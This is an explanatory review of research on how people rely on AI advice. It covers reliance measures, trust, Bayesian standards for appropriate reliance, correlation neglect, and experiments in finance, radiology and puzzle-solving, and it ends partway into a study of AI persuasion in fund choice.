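# Risk propensity, trust and decision fatigue when people rely on AI advice

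## What does it mean to rely on AI advice, and how is it measured?

AI advice is a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a person who makes the final decision. A radiologist may get a recommendation about a scan, or a loan officer about an applicant, and anyone with a phone can get one on almost any subject. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) distinguish these advisory systems from software that acts by itself. They also distinguish asking for advice from using it. Research on reliance is mostly about how people use advice once they have it.

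Suppose a woman has £10,000 in a savings account and plans to leave it there. She describes her circumstances to a chatbot, which recommends moving most of the money into a fund of company shares. Asking AI for financial advice is fairly common. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites a survey in which 51% of 4,000 US consumers reported using AI for financial advice or information. It also cites a nationally representative survey in which only 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools.

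*Reliance* is acting on an AI's advice, as when an investor moves her money because an AI recommended it. Following wrong advice is *over-reliance*, and rejecting right advice is *under-reliance*. A person who follows the advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong shows *appropriate reliance*. People don't know beforehand which advice is right, so how closely they can approach this ideal is a separate question. Appropriate reliance is hard to judge with investments, since sound advice can lose money and poor advice can make it, so experimenters mostly use questions with a fixed correct answer.

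Several things about the woman could affect her decision. One is *trust*, the attitude that an AI will help her reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she could be harmed. It builds on her *trust propensity*, a general readiness to trust that she had before she used this chatbot. Another is her *risk propensity*, her tendency to take or avoid risks. This differs from how risky she thinks the fund is, since someone who likes taking risks can still recognize that a fund is risky.

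She may also be asking at the end of a long day. *Decision fatigue* is the proposed decline in the effort or quality of people's decisions after they have made many of them. It differs from *cognitive load*, the mental demand of a task while a person is doing it. Comparing the fees of six funds is demanding even as the first decision of the day. Her *AI understanding* is her knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, which researchers measure with a test or by asking people to rate themselves. She might also want a human adviser. Psychologists call it *algorithm aversion* when people prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs at least as well.

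### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Researchers distinguish between trusting AI advice and relying on it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) take their definition of trust from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 article on automation, and treat reliance as observable behaviour. They measured trust with a questionnaire that asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." They measured reliance by observing what people did with the advice.

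They give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the recommendation is the best option available. Another client may trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation as a mistake.

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found both mismatches in its interviews with students. The students trusted human experts more but relied more on AI. They rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge, but social barriers made the experts harder to consult. The evidence is qualitative, and "reliance" included choosing whom to consult, so the term covers both asking for advice and using it.

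People can also trust an adviser highly without changing their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 after the chatbot, £28.30 after a human adviser and £30.40 after no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. This may be partly because the chatbot and human advisers both suggested about £36 on average when they suggested an amount, so people who trusted their adviser more were not getting different advice. The experiment is good evidence against using trust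 ratings as a substitute for measuring behaviour, but weaker evidence about whether trust affects behaviour when the advice differs.

Even when trust and reliance are correlated, the relationship can be modest. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust ratings correlated at 0.425 with the tendency to follow the AI, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. This result needs caution because the correlations within the separate experimental conditions were negative, from −0.17 to −0.35, which is hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall.

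Some researchers add to the confusion by calling the behaviour "trust" as well. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, use the word for how far people shift towards a machine's recommendation. They do so knowingly, citing earlier experiments in which what people reported did not match what they did. One of these experiments led its researchers to coin the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

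### The advice-taking experiment

The standard experiment comes from research on advice between people, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. The judge is the person who decides, and the advisor is whoever or whatever gives the advice. A participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then answers it again, free to keep or change the first answer.

Schemmer and colleagues ran a typical version with 200 people recruited online. Each participant read a hotel review, judged whether it was genuine or fake, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction, and for half of the participants, the words that had most influenced it were highlighted. Participants then judged the review again. Each participant did this for 16 reviews and earned an extra 12 cents for every correct decision.

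Researchers record the first judgement to learn what the person would have done without the AI. If the woman with the savings had already wanted the fund, her buying it would not be evidence of the chatbot's influence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this two-step procedure. Four, including some that used both designs, showed the advice together with the question. The two-step procedure is less realistic in one respect, because outside the laboratory many people ask a chatbot before they have formed a view, and the experiment makes them form one first. Twenty of the 22 experiments also tested novices on tasks such as sorting reviews or identifying birds, and about a third simulated the AI.

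Newer experiments replace the one-line prediction with a conversation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, before answering again. They also varied whether participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded people 48% of the time without this feedback and 21% of the time with it. Love and colleagues gave feedback after every trial, whereas Schemmer and colleagues gave it only during practice. Differences in feedback can therefore lead two experiments to report different levels of reliance, even if their participants have similar personalities.

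### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually calculate the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say the woman plans to invest £100 a month, the chatbot recommends £160, and she settles on £130. She has moved £30 of the £60 between her plan and the recommendation, so the weight is 30/60, or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at £100 and 1 if she had moved to £160.

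The weight cannot be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator of the formula is zero. When the two are close, a small change in the estimate can produce a large weight. For example, someone who goes from 100 to 104 after advice of 102 has a weight of 2. The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice. Researchers have to decide how to handle such trials, and their decisions can shift the average.

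*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. People typically give their own first estimate more weight than somebody else's. These figures are for advice in general, most of it from other people, and are a useful benchmark for AI advice.

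The average weight people give to advice can be misleading. Love and colleagues point out that a mean weight of 0.3 might come from a person who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or from one who ignores it on 70% of trials and adopts it outright on the other 30%. Earlier work on human advice by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, which looks like a mixture of habits. To see what individuals do, Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display before and after seeing a machine's recommendation, over a large number of trials. Averaging was the most common pattern in that task. Research on whether fatigue or a taste for risk changes reliance should examine the spread of weights as well as the mean, because a tired person might compromise less and adopt advice outright more often without any change in the average.

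The weight of advice also does not measure whether moving toward the advice made the estimate more accurate. Suppose a person's first estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and the final estimate is 130. This shift cuts the error from 50 to 20 if the true value is 150, but doubles it from 10 to 20 if the true value is 110.

### Yes-or-no choices

Many decisions have no halfway point, so researchers count how often people follow the advice. The *agreement rate* is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The *switching rate* is the share of trials in which the person changed to the AI's answer, counting only trials where their first judgement differed from the advice. Neither rate takes into account which answer was correct, which is a serious limitation, as some invented data show.

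Here one participant answers eight yes-or-no questions. The last two columns give two possible sets of correct answers.

| Trial | First judgement | AI advice | Final judgement | Correct answer, case A | Correct answer, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
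| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 8 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The participant's behaviour is identical in both cases. The final judgement matches the advice on seven of eight trials, an agreement rate of 88%. On four of those seven, the participant had already given the AI's answer, so a person who ignored the AI would still agree with it on 50% of trials. The advice raises the participant's number of correct answers from five to eight in case A and lowers it from seven to four in case B.

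To tell the cases apart, a measure must use the correct answers. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the person followed, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that the person rejected. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a stricter pair of measures, which exclude every trial where the person's first judgement agreed with the advice. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of trials in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 1 on both.

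| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Switching rate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Over-reliance rate | 0/1 | 3/3 |
| Under-reliance rate | 0/7 | 1/5 |
| Relative AI reliance | 3/3 | 0/1 |
| Relative self-reliance | 1/1 | 0/3 |
| Correct first judgements | 5/8 | 7/8 |
| Correct final judgements | 8/8 | 4/8 |

In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw no highlighted words had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of 30%. Because they chose between two answers, this means they switched to the AI's answer in 30% of cases when it would have corrected them and in 28% when it would have misled them. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could spot wrong advice, but such similar switching rates look much more like a general reluctance to switch. Participants' accuracy also fell slightly after they saw the advice, from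 55.5% to 53.9%. The highlighted words raised relative AI reliance to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while the average trust rating barely changed (4.40 out of 7, against 4.45 without them).

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis found final accuracy in 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed, over-reliance in 13, relative AI reliance in 10, relative self-reliance in nine, and agreement, switching and under-reliance in eight each. They sort the studies into three approaches. Ten studies take a "traditional" view, which compares the final decision with the correct answer and ignores the person's first judgement. People therefore count as over-reliant even if they were wrong from the outset and the AI only confirmed their answer. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, which excludes such trials because,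 on this view, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The remaining two take a "dominance" view, which assesses whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful and labels each combination of first judgement, advice and final decision separately.

Papers can use the same name for measures that are calculated differently. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis list for over- and under-reliance divide by all the trials on which the person and the AI at first disagreed. With that denominator, the over-reliance rate in case B is 3/4, compared with 3/3 in the table above. A reader therefore has to check the denominators before comparing percentages from different papers.

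Researchers also have not agreed on when reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several criteria from earlier work. Reliance could count as excessive when people accept advice more often than it is correct, or when they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. A more demanding criterion compares how often people accept wrong advice when they would have been right alone with how often they accept right advice when they would have been wrong alone. Reliance is excessive by all of these criteria in case B and by none in case A, but the criteria seldom all agree on real results.

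These measures all require a correct answer. Deciding how much to give to charity has no correct answer, and neither do many of the questions people now ask chatbots. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for this kind of open-ended output. In such cases, an experiment can show that advice changed someone's decision, but not whether the new decision was better.

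### When a study measures only intentions

Some researchers measure *intended reliance* instead of observing decisions. Kapadia and colleagues gave 285 US adults short accounts of other people's financial dilemmas, each with a piece of advice. Participants rated whether they would trust the advice in that person's place and whether they would feel comfortable following it. The second rating measured intended reliance. Trust was its strongest correlate, and a model that combined trust with participants' other opinions of the advice accounted for 83% of its variation.

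That fit is remarkably tight, which makes it suspect as evidence about behaviour. The same person gave both ratings, about the same text, within minutes, so a good overall impression would raise both. Participants had nothing to lose by following or rejecting the advice. They gave no judgement before seeing it, so the study could not measure whether it changed their minds, and none of the recommendations were wrong, so the study could not detect over-reliance. The 18% that trust accounted for in the fact-checking experiment comes from a different task and a much simpler model, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but participants in that experiment did have to settle on an answer.

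Measuring people's intentions to rely on advice is still useful, especially when it would be unethical to let them act on bad advice, but the results should be labelled as intentions. Figliè and colleagues compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts among 134 industrial decision-makers and asked how willing they would be to rely on the system for later decisions. They consistently call this measure "intended reliance" and treat it as a precursor to the behaviour.

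### From the person to the decision

Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, sort the influences on decisions made with a language model's help into technological, psychological and decision-specific factors. Trust, risk propensity and decision fatigue are all psychological factors, and each has a proposed link to reliance. The link with trust is the most intuitive, because people who think an AI will help them should follow it more. It is harder to predict whether risk propensity would increase or decrease reliance. The woman with the savings might follow an unfamiliar chatbot because she enjoys a gamble, or she might prefer to gamble on her own hunch. Fatigue could lead her to accept the recommendation without the effort of checking it, or simply to leave the money where it is.

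AI understanding is a possible *moderator*, a variable that changes the size or direction of another variable's effect. For example, trust might lead less automatically to reliance in someone who knows how chatbots go wrong. A *mediator*, by contrast, is a variable through which one variable is supposed to affect another. If tiredness made the woman more trusting, and the added trust made her buy the fund, trust would mediate the effect of her fatigue on her reliance.

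## How much should a person rely on an AI?

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that a fair standard for reliance has to depend on what the person could have known when deciding, because perfectly appropriate reliance would require knowing the answers in advance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines such a standard using a hypothetical rational decision-maker who must choose between the person's answer and the AI's with only the information available at the time. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which this decision-maker would side with the AI.

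Without a standard for how much people should rely on an AI, nobody can tell whether something that changes their reliance is harmful. For example, if tiredness makes people accept more advice, it hurts those who already accepted too much and helps those who accepted too little.

### Weighing two independent opinions

Suppose the woman with the savings wants to know whether she would owe tax on a withdrawal. The answer is yes or no, and both are equally likely beforehand. She gets such questions right 60% of the time, and the chatbot 80%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the chatbot does no worse on the questions she gets wrong. Over 100 questions, both would be right on 48, only the chatbot on 32, only the woman on 12, and neither on 8.

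They disagree on 44 of the questions, and the chatbot is right on 32 of those, or 73%. They agree on 56, and their shared answer is right on 48 of those, or 86%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results for any pair of accuracies. If the person's accuracy is p and the AI's is q, then when they disagree:

odds that the AI is right = [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

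Here that is (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.6/0.4) = 2.67, or a probability of 73%. When they agree, multiplying the two odds gives 4 × 1.5 = 6, or 86%.

So the woman should side with the chatbot when they disagree. But if she always does this, she will be right on 80% of the questions, the same as if she had no opinion of her own. Her opinion helps only if she can tell when it is likely to be right. Suppose she has read up on a quarter of the questions and gets 90% of those right, and guesses on the rest. Her overall accuracy is still 60%. But when she and the chatbot disagree on a question she has studied, she is more likely to be right, because the chatbot is right in only 31% of those cases. If she keeps her own answers on the questions she has studied and follows the chatbot on the others, she will get 82.5% right. She will then side with the chatbot in 85% of all disagreements, which is the appropriate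 level of reliance given what she knows.

She would still follow a lot of wrong advice. On Schemmer and colleagues' measures, her relative AI reliance would be 94% and her relative self-reliance only 38%. But no other way of choosing between the two answers would make her more accurate, so following wrong advice is not always a failure of judgement.

The starting probabilities also matter. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. After two independent flags, it rises to 83.1%.

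By the same reasoning, a person should weight each numerical estimate in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. If the AI's errors are typically half the size of the person's, its precision is four times as high, so the right weight of advice is 80%. For an independent adviser who is exactly as good as the person, the right weight is 50%, which is more than the 37% that Bailey and colleagues found people give to advisers described in neutral terms.

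### Shared evidence

The woman and the chatbot may have learned about tax from the same web page. In the extreme case, the chatbot's answer already reflects everything she knows. It is right 80% of the time whether or not she agrees, so her agreement shouldn't make her more confident in it. If she treated the two opinions as independent, she would wrongly put the chance that it is right at 86% when they agree. Assuming independence causes a far larger error in the medical example. If the AI flags exactly the patients that the doctor flags, because both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, the chance of disease stays at 6.5% after the second flag.

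*Correlation neglect* means counting shared evidence twice. In the tax example, it makes the woman overconfident but doesn't change her answer, because she would side with the chatbot anyway. It lowers accuracy when the double-counted evidence outweighs better evidence on the other side.

Suppose someone has three independent clues, each of which points to the right answer 70% of the time. If she goes with the majority, she is right 78% of the time. She then consults an AI whose recommendation comes entirely from the first clue, and she counts it as a fourth clue. Whenever the other two clues oppose the first, she faces a tie. If she breaks ties with a coin toss, her accuracy falls to 74%. An AI with no evidence would have left her at 78%, so the more capable AI makes her less accurate. The harm disappears if the AI improves further and uses two of her clues, because counting both twice never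 overturns the majority of the three.

People do make this mistake. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, had participants combine information from several sources, which overlapped for some participants. On a scale from 0 (no neglect of the overlap) to 1 (complete neglect), the median for those participants was 0.68. With higher stakes, which nearly doubled average earnings, it was 0.65. In a simpler version of the task the median fell to 0.00, so Enke and Zimmermann attribute much of the problem to complexity.

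*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from professionals. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without predictions from CheXpert, an AI system from 2019. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when both were judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. Its predictions changed the radiologists' assessments but did not improve them on average. The predictions improved assessments when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when it was uncertain.

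Agarwal and colleagues compared several statistical models of how the radiologists had combined the evidence. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, where 1 is full weight, and treated it as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. Treating it as independent counts any shared evidence twice, which can explain the damage because it can shift their judgment too far or even in the wrong direction. The low weight can't explain the damage by itself, since someone who moves too little in the right direction is still better off than with no advice.

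### A model of double-counting and trust

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) models both errors together. The person and the AI each have a set of clues about a two-option question, and the *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each set of clues adds up to a score, which is positive for one answer, negative for the other, and further from zero when the evidence is stronger.

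Two parameters describe the person. *Correlation awareness* runs from 0, for someone who treats all of the AI's evidence as new, to 1, for someone who allows fully for the overlap. *Trust* is a multiplier on the AI's score, with 1 for full weight and lower values for a discount. Despite its name, this second parameter describes a form of reliance, not an attitude. For a person with no correlation awareness, the rule is simple:

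combined score = own score + trust × AI's score

In this model, a perfectly rational person using the AI never does worse than either would alone. When people neglect the overlap, there are three regions. In *complementarity*, the person with the AI is more accurate than either alone. In *impairment*, the person alone is most accurate, and in *automation*, the AI alone is.

AI advice can make a person less accurate only if the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2, which at full trust means that the person already has more than half of the AI's clues. Suppose someone is 76% accurate alone, gives the AI full weight and already has 90% of its clues. According to the model's formulas, her accuracy falls to 75% as the AI improves from useless to 65% accurate. She is back at 76% when the AI reaches about 74%, and from about 77% the AI is more accurate alone than the two are together. She loses only one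 percentage point at worst, but the range in which the two should work together, from about 74% to 77%, is also very narrow. Lower trust would protect her from a weak, redundant AI because she would double-count the shared clues less heavily, but the AI would also start to do better alone at a lower level of accuracy.

Kong and colleagues then estimated the parameters from the *ChatBench* dataset (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which was built from multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They used the cases that followed the two-step procedure, where the advice came from a conversation with one of two AI models. Across the 2,199 such cases in which the AI made a definite recommendation, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

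| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Estimated overlap | 7% | 13% |
| Region | Automation | Border of complementarity and automation |

The estimate for trust was 0.285, which means people gave the AI's information just over a quarter of the weight that a Bayes-rational person would. They chose GPT-4o's answer in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right chose GPT-4o's in 92%, and was 2.6 points more accurate than they were. An exhausted participant who accepted every recommendation from GPT-4o would have scored 88.4%, higher than the participants who considered whether to accept them. With Llama-3.1-8b, the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule could not use.

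The figure of a quarter probably overstates people's mistake. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence on a question by its success rate over up to 50 attempts at that question. Participants saw only one conversation and were not shown that rate, so they could hardly give it full weight. Some of what the model classifies as too little trust may therefore have been reasonable caution.

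ChatBench is also a weak test of correlation neglect. At a trust of 0.285, impairment would require an overlap above 86%, but the overlaps in the table are only 7% and 13%, and a second estimation method gave 48% and 37%. Estimates of correlation awareness also differed, at 1 with the first method and 0.315 with the second. Kong and colleagues can reject complete neglect, but little more. The radiologists are better evidence that double-counting does harm in practice.

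### What changes as AI becomes more accurate

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b date from 2024, and today's leading models are much more accurate. This changes which mistake is worse. The table shows the results for 1,000 two-option questions if the person's accuracy stays at 60% and errors are independent.

| AI accuracy | Only the AI is right | Only the person is right | Chance that the AI is right in a disagreement |
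|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| 60% | 240 | 240 | 50% |
| 80% | 320 | 120 | 73% |
| 90% | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| 95% | 380 | 30 | 93% |
| 99% | 396 | 6 | 98.5% |

Someone who always rejects the AI's answer in a disagreement gets the questions in the second column wrong, and someone who always accepts it gets those in the third column wrong. When the AI is 60% accurate, both policies lead to the same number of wrong answers. Always rejecting leads to 2.7 times as many wrong answers as always accepting when the AI is 80% accurate, and 66 times as many when it is 99% accurate. If the person and the AI share evidence, the individual entries change, but the difference between the two columns always equals the difference between the AI's accuracy and the person's.

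The over-reliance rate can therefore be misleading for a very accurate AI. A person who accepts every answer from the 99% accurate system has an over-reliance rate of 100%, the worst possible, but loses only six questions in 1,000 as a result. She would be justified in overruling that system only if she were more than 99% sure of her own answer.

How much a person should rely on an AI depends on its accuracy on the question at hand, which may differ from its overall accuracy. A chatbot that gets 99% of tax questions right may get only half of them right when the rules have just changed, so someone who knows about the change should be much more willing to overrule it.

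### What the rule leaves out

The calculations so far treat all errors as equally bad. In medicine, missing a disease is usually worse than ordering a needless test. If missing the disease is 15 times as bad, even the 6.5% chance of disease after a single flag justifies the test. The best decision can therefore differ from the most probable answer, and people who weigh the possible losses differently can reasonably act differently on the same advice.

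The rule also leaves out the option of checking, which takes time. Agarwal and colleagues include the cost of radiologists' time when deciding who should handle each case, and they find that it is usually best to use either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Checking also catches fewer errors as AI improves. If the woman looked up the answer after every disagreement, she would find the chatbot wrong in 27 of 100 disagreements at an accuracy of 80%, but in only one or two at 99%. Whether checking is worth the effort depends on how serious a mistake would be for her.

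The hardest requirement is knowing how accurate the person and the AI each are. Amin and colleagues point out that a person would need to know how reliable the AI is, how reliable she is, and how much their evidence overlaps. Published test scores are a poor guide to how well people perform with an AI, since Chang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it.

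A rough guess at the chatbot's accuracy can still be useful. If the woman thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be 60% or 95% accurate, she can use the average, 77.5%, and conclude that it has a 70% chance of being right when they disagree. Few people have even that much information, so they have to use their trust in the chatbot in place of an estimate of its accuracy.

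## Do people who trust an AI follow it more?

People who trust an AI generally follow it more, but how much more depends on what kind of trust researchers measure. A person's current trust in a particular system seems to be the best predictor of whether she will follow its next recommendation. Her opinion of AI in general is a weaker predictor, and her trust propensity predicts almost nothing. This ranking is tentative because it comes from comparing separate experiments with different tasks and participants.

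### Three levels of trust

The woman with the savings may have high trust propensity, a general tendency to trust others that might lead her to lend her car to the neighbours. She will also have some view of AI in general, from the news and from other products she has tried. Her trust in the chatbot she is using now is narrower, and it can change with every answer. These can differ, so she might be wary of strangers and of AI, yet trust this chatbot because it was right about her tax last month.

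Surveys mostly ask about AI in general. Investment Week's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media* (2026) reports research by the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, on people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or are considering them. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for TV and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. But 73% also knew that AI can give inaccurate information, so many must trust AI tools despite knowing this. That is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of what any of them would do with a particular recommendation.

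*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which trust propensity, a person's general readiness to trust, did not predict reliance on AI. This may be because trust propensity matters most when people know nothing about an adviser, and after a few answers they can judge the adviser on those instead.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how trust in AI relates to behaviour. They gave people seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, two printers might need two minutes to print two pages, and people have to work out how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages. Many people want to answer 50 minutes, but the correct answer is two minutes.

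Some participants could choose to consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory, and 238 of them had the chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
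| Participants' accuracy | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Share of puzzles on which they consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Share of its answers they followed, if they consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because participants did not answer before consulting it and many people would have given the same faulty answer without it.

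The fall in accuracy is better evidence, because the faulty answers were chosen at random. Accuracy was 14 points lower than without a chatbot, and this average includes puzzles on which participants never consulted it. If the chatbot had no effect on those, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the 53% of puzzles where they did consult it.

Even so, people with the chatbot did slightly better overall. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so their average accuracy was about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy, from 65% to 77%, and did not fall significantly among participants who happened to get more faulty answers.

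After the puzzles, participants completed a three-item scale of trust in AI. Those who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its faulty answers. Each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following a faulty answer by 3.47. For example, if someone with average trust follows 80% of faulty answers, someone one standard deviation above average would follow about 93%, and someone one standard deviation below would follow about 54%.

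Shaw and Nave then pooled this experiment with a small online sample and two other experiments, one of which added a time limit and the other payment and feedback. The combined data covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. The odds of a correct answer were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied this ratio by 2.81, so it would be about 45 for a person one standard deviation above the average and about 6 for a person one below. The accuracy of more trusting people therefore depended much more on whether the chatbot was right. That is bad for them when the chatbot is wrong half the time, but they would have done best with one that was nearly always right.

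In the pooled data, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time and replaced it with the right one 20% of the time. In the remaining 7% of cases, they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of adopting the error rather than correcting it by 4.36.

These are strong associations, but participants rated their trust only after the task, so the task may have shaped the ratings. Suppose two people start with the same trust, and only one notices that one of the AI's answers is wrong. She rejects it and then trusts AI less, while the other person adopts it and trusts AI as much as before. Trust and following the AI would then be correlated even if trust didn't influence either person's decision. This is especially a concern in the experiment with feedback, where participants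 found out after each puzzle whether they had been right.

Differences in ability are a less convincing explanation. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer faulty answers, so the apparent effect of trust might have come from lower ability among people who trusted the AI more. But the personal measures in the first experiment were only weakly correlated with one another, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.19.

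### Disliking AI is little protection

Attitudes to AI can also be a poor guide to behaviour. In 2026 investment experiments with more than 1,250 people at City St George's, University of London, participants preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced their decisions about as much. Ракурс's *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей, установили ученые* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people, scientists have found"), a Ukrainian news report, explains that people find the advice useful, and that this outweighs their dislike of AI.

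Musso and Kappes (2023) had already run two experiments of this kind at the same university, with 138 and 578 people. Participants said which adviser they would prefer, then played an investment game for money with advice from either an AI or a human. The game lasted 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second, long enough for people to form an opinion of the advice itself.

A preference for human advice is mainly about whom to ask. Once people see a recommendation, they have to decide whether it is any good, and their dislike of its source may not matter much. The preference could matter more in everyday life than in these experiments, because people who prefer a human adviser might never open the chatbot.

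Adding a human can make AI advice more attractive. In a field experiment on investment advice, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*) found that human involvement benefited customers mostly through its emotional appeal. They describe the human as a "peripheral cue", something that persuades without being part of the argument. Trust in the adviser can therefore affect how much people rely on the advice, even when that trust has nothing to do with the advice's quality.

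Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found that people with a more favourable attitude to AI made poorer decisions. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half synthetic, and asked them to say which were which. Each face came with a prediction, which one group believed came from an AI and the other believed came from humans. The researchers had made up all the predictions, and half were wrong. The AI group agreed with 76% of the right predictions and 45% of the wrong ones, and the figures for the human group were almost the same.

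Participants then rated statements about AI, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Those who rejected the negative statements more firmly scored lower on *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure of discrimination (0 is none, 3 is nearly perfect). In the AI group, d′ was 0.19 lower for each additional point of rejection on the five-point attitude scale, a sizeable difference given the average of 0.87. The researchers found no such association in the human group.

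Pearson and colleagues interpret d′ as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. However, the formula in their article compares how often people agreed with correct and incorrect predictions, so it measures how well they told good advice from bad. Applying the formula to the average agreement rates closely reproduces the published scores, so this seems to be what they calculated.

If so, their second score, which they interpret as a bias towards answering "real", measures a general tendency to agree with the predictions. Attitudes to AI did not predict that score, so people who liked AI apparently did not follow more advice than others. They were, however, worse at choosing which advice to follow. People with a greater propensity to trust other humans did agree with the predictions slightly more, whichever source they believed the predictions came from. Here too, the researchers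 measured attitudes after the task. Feedback on the 80 faces might have changed participants' minds about AI, but they received none.

A person may also have a reason to distrust whoever runs the AI. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested this with a choice between two index fund providers. Participants decided how much to pay into a savings plan each period and then picked a provider. Both funds followed the same index, but one provider charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller share of the final value.

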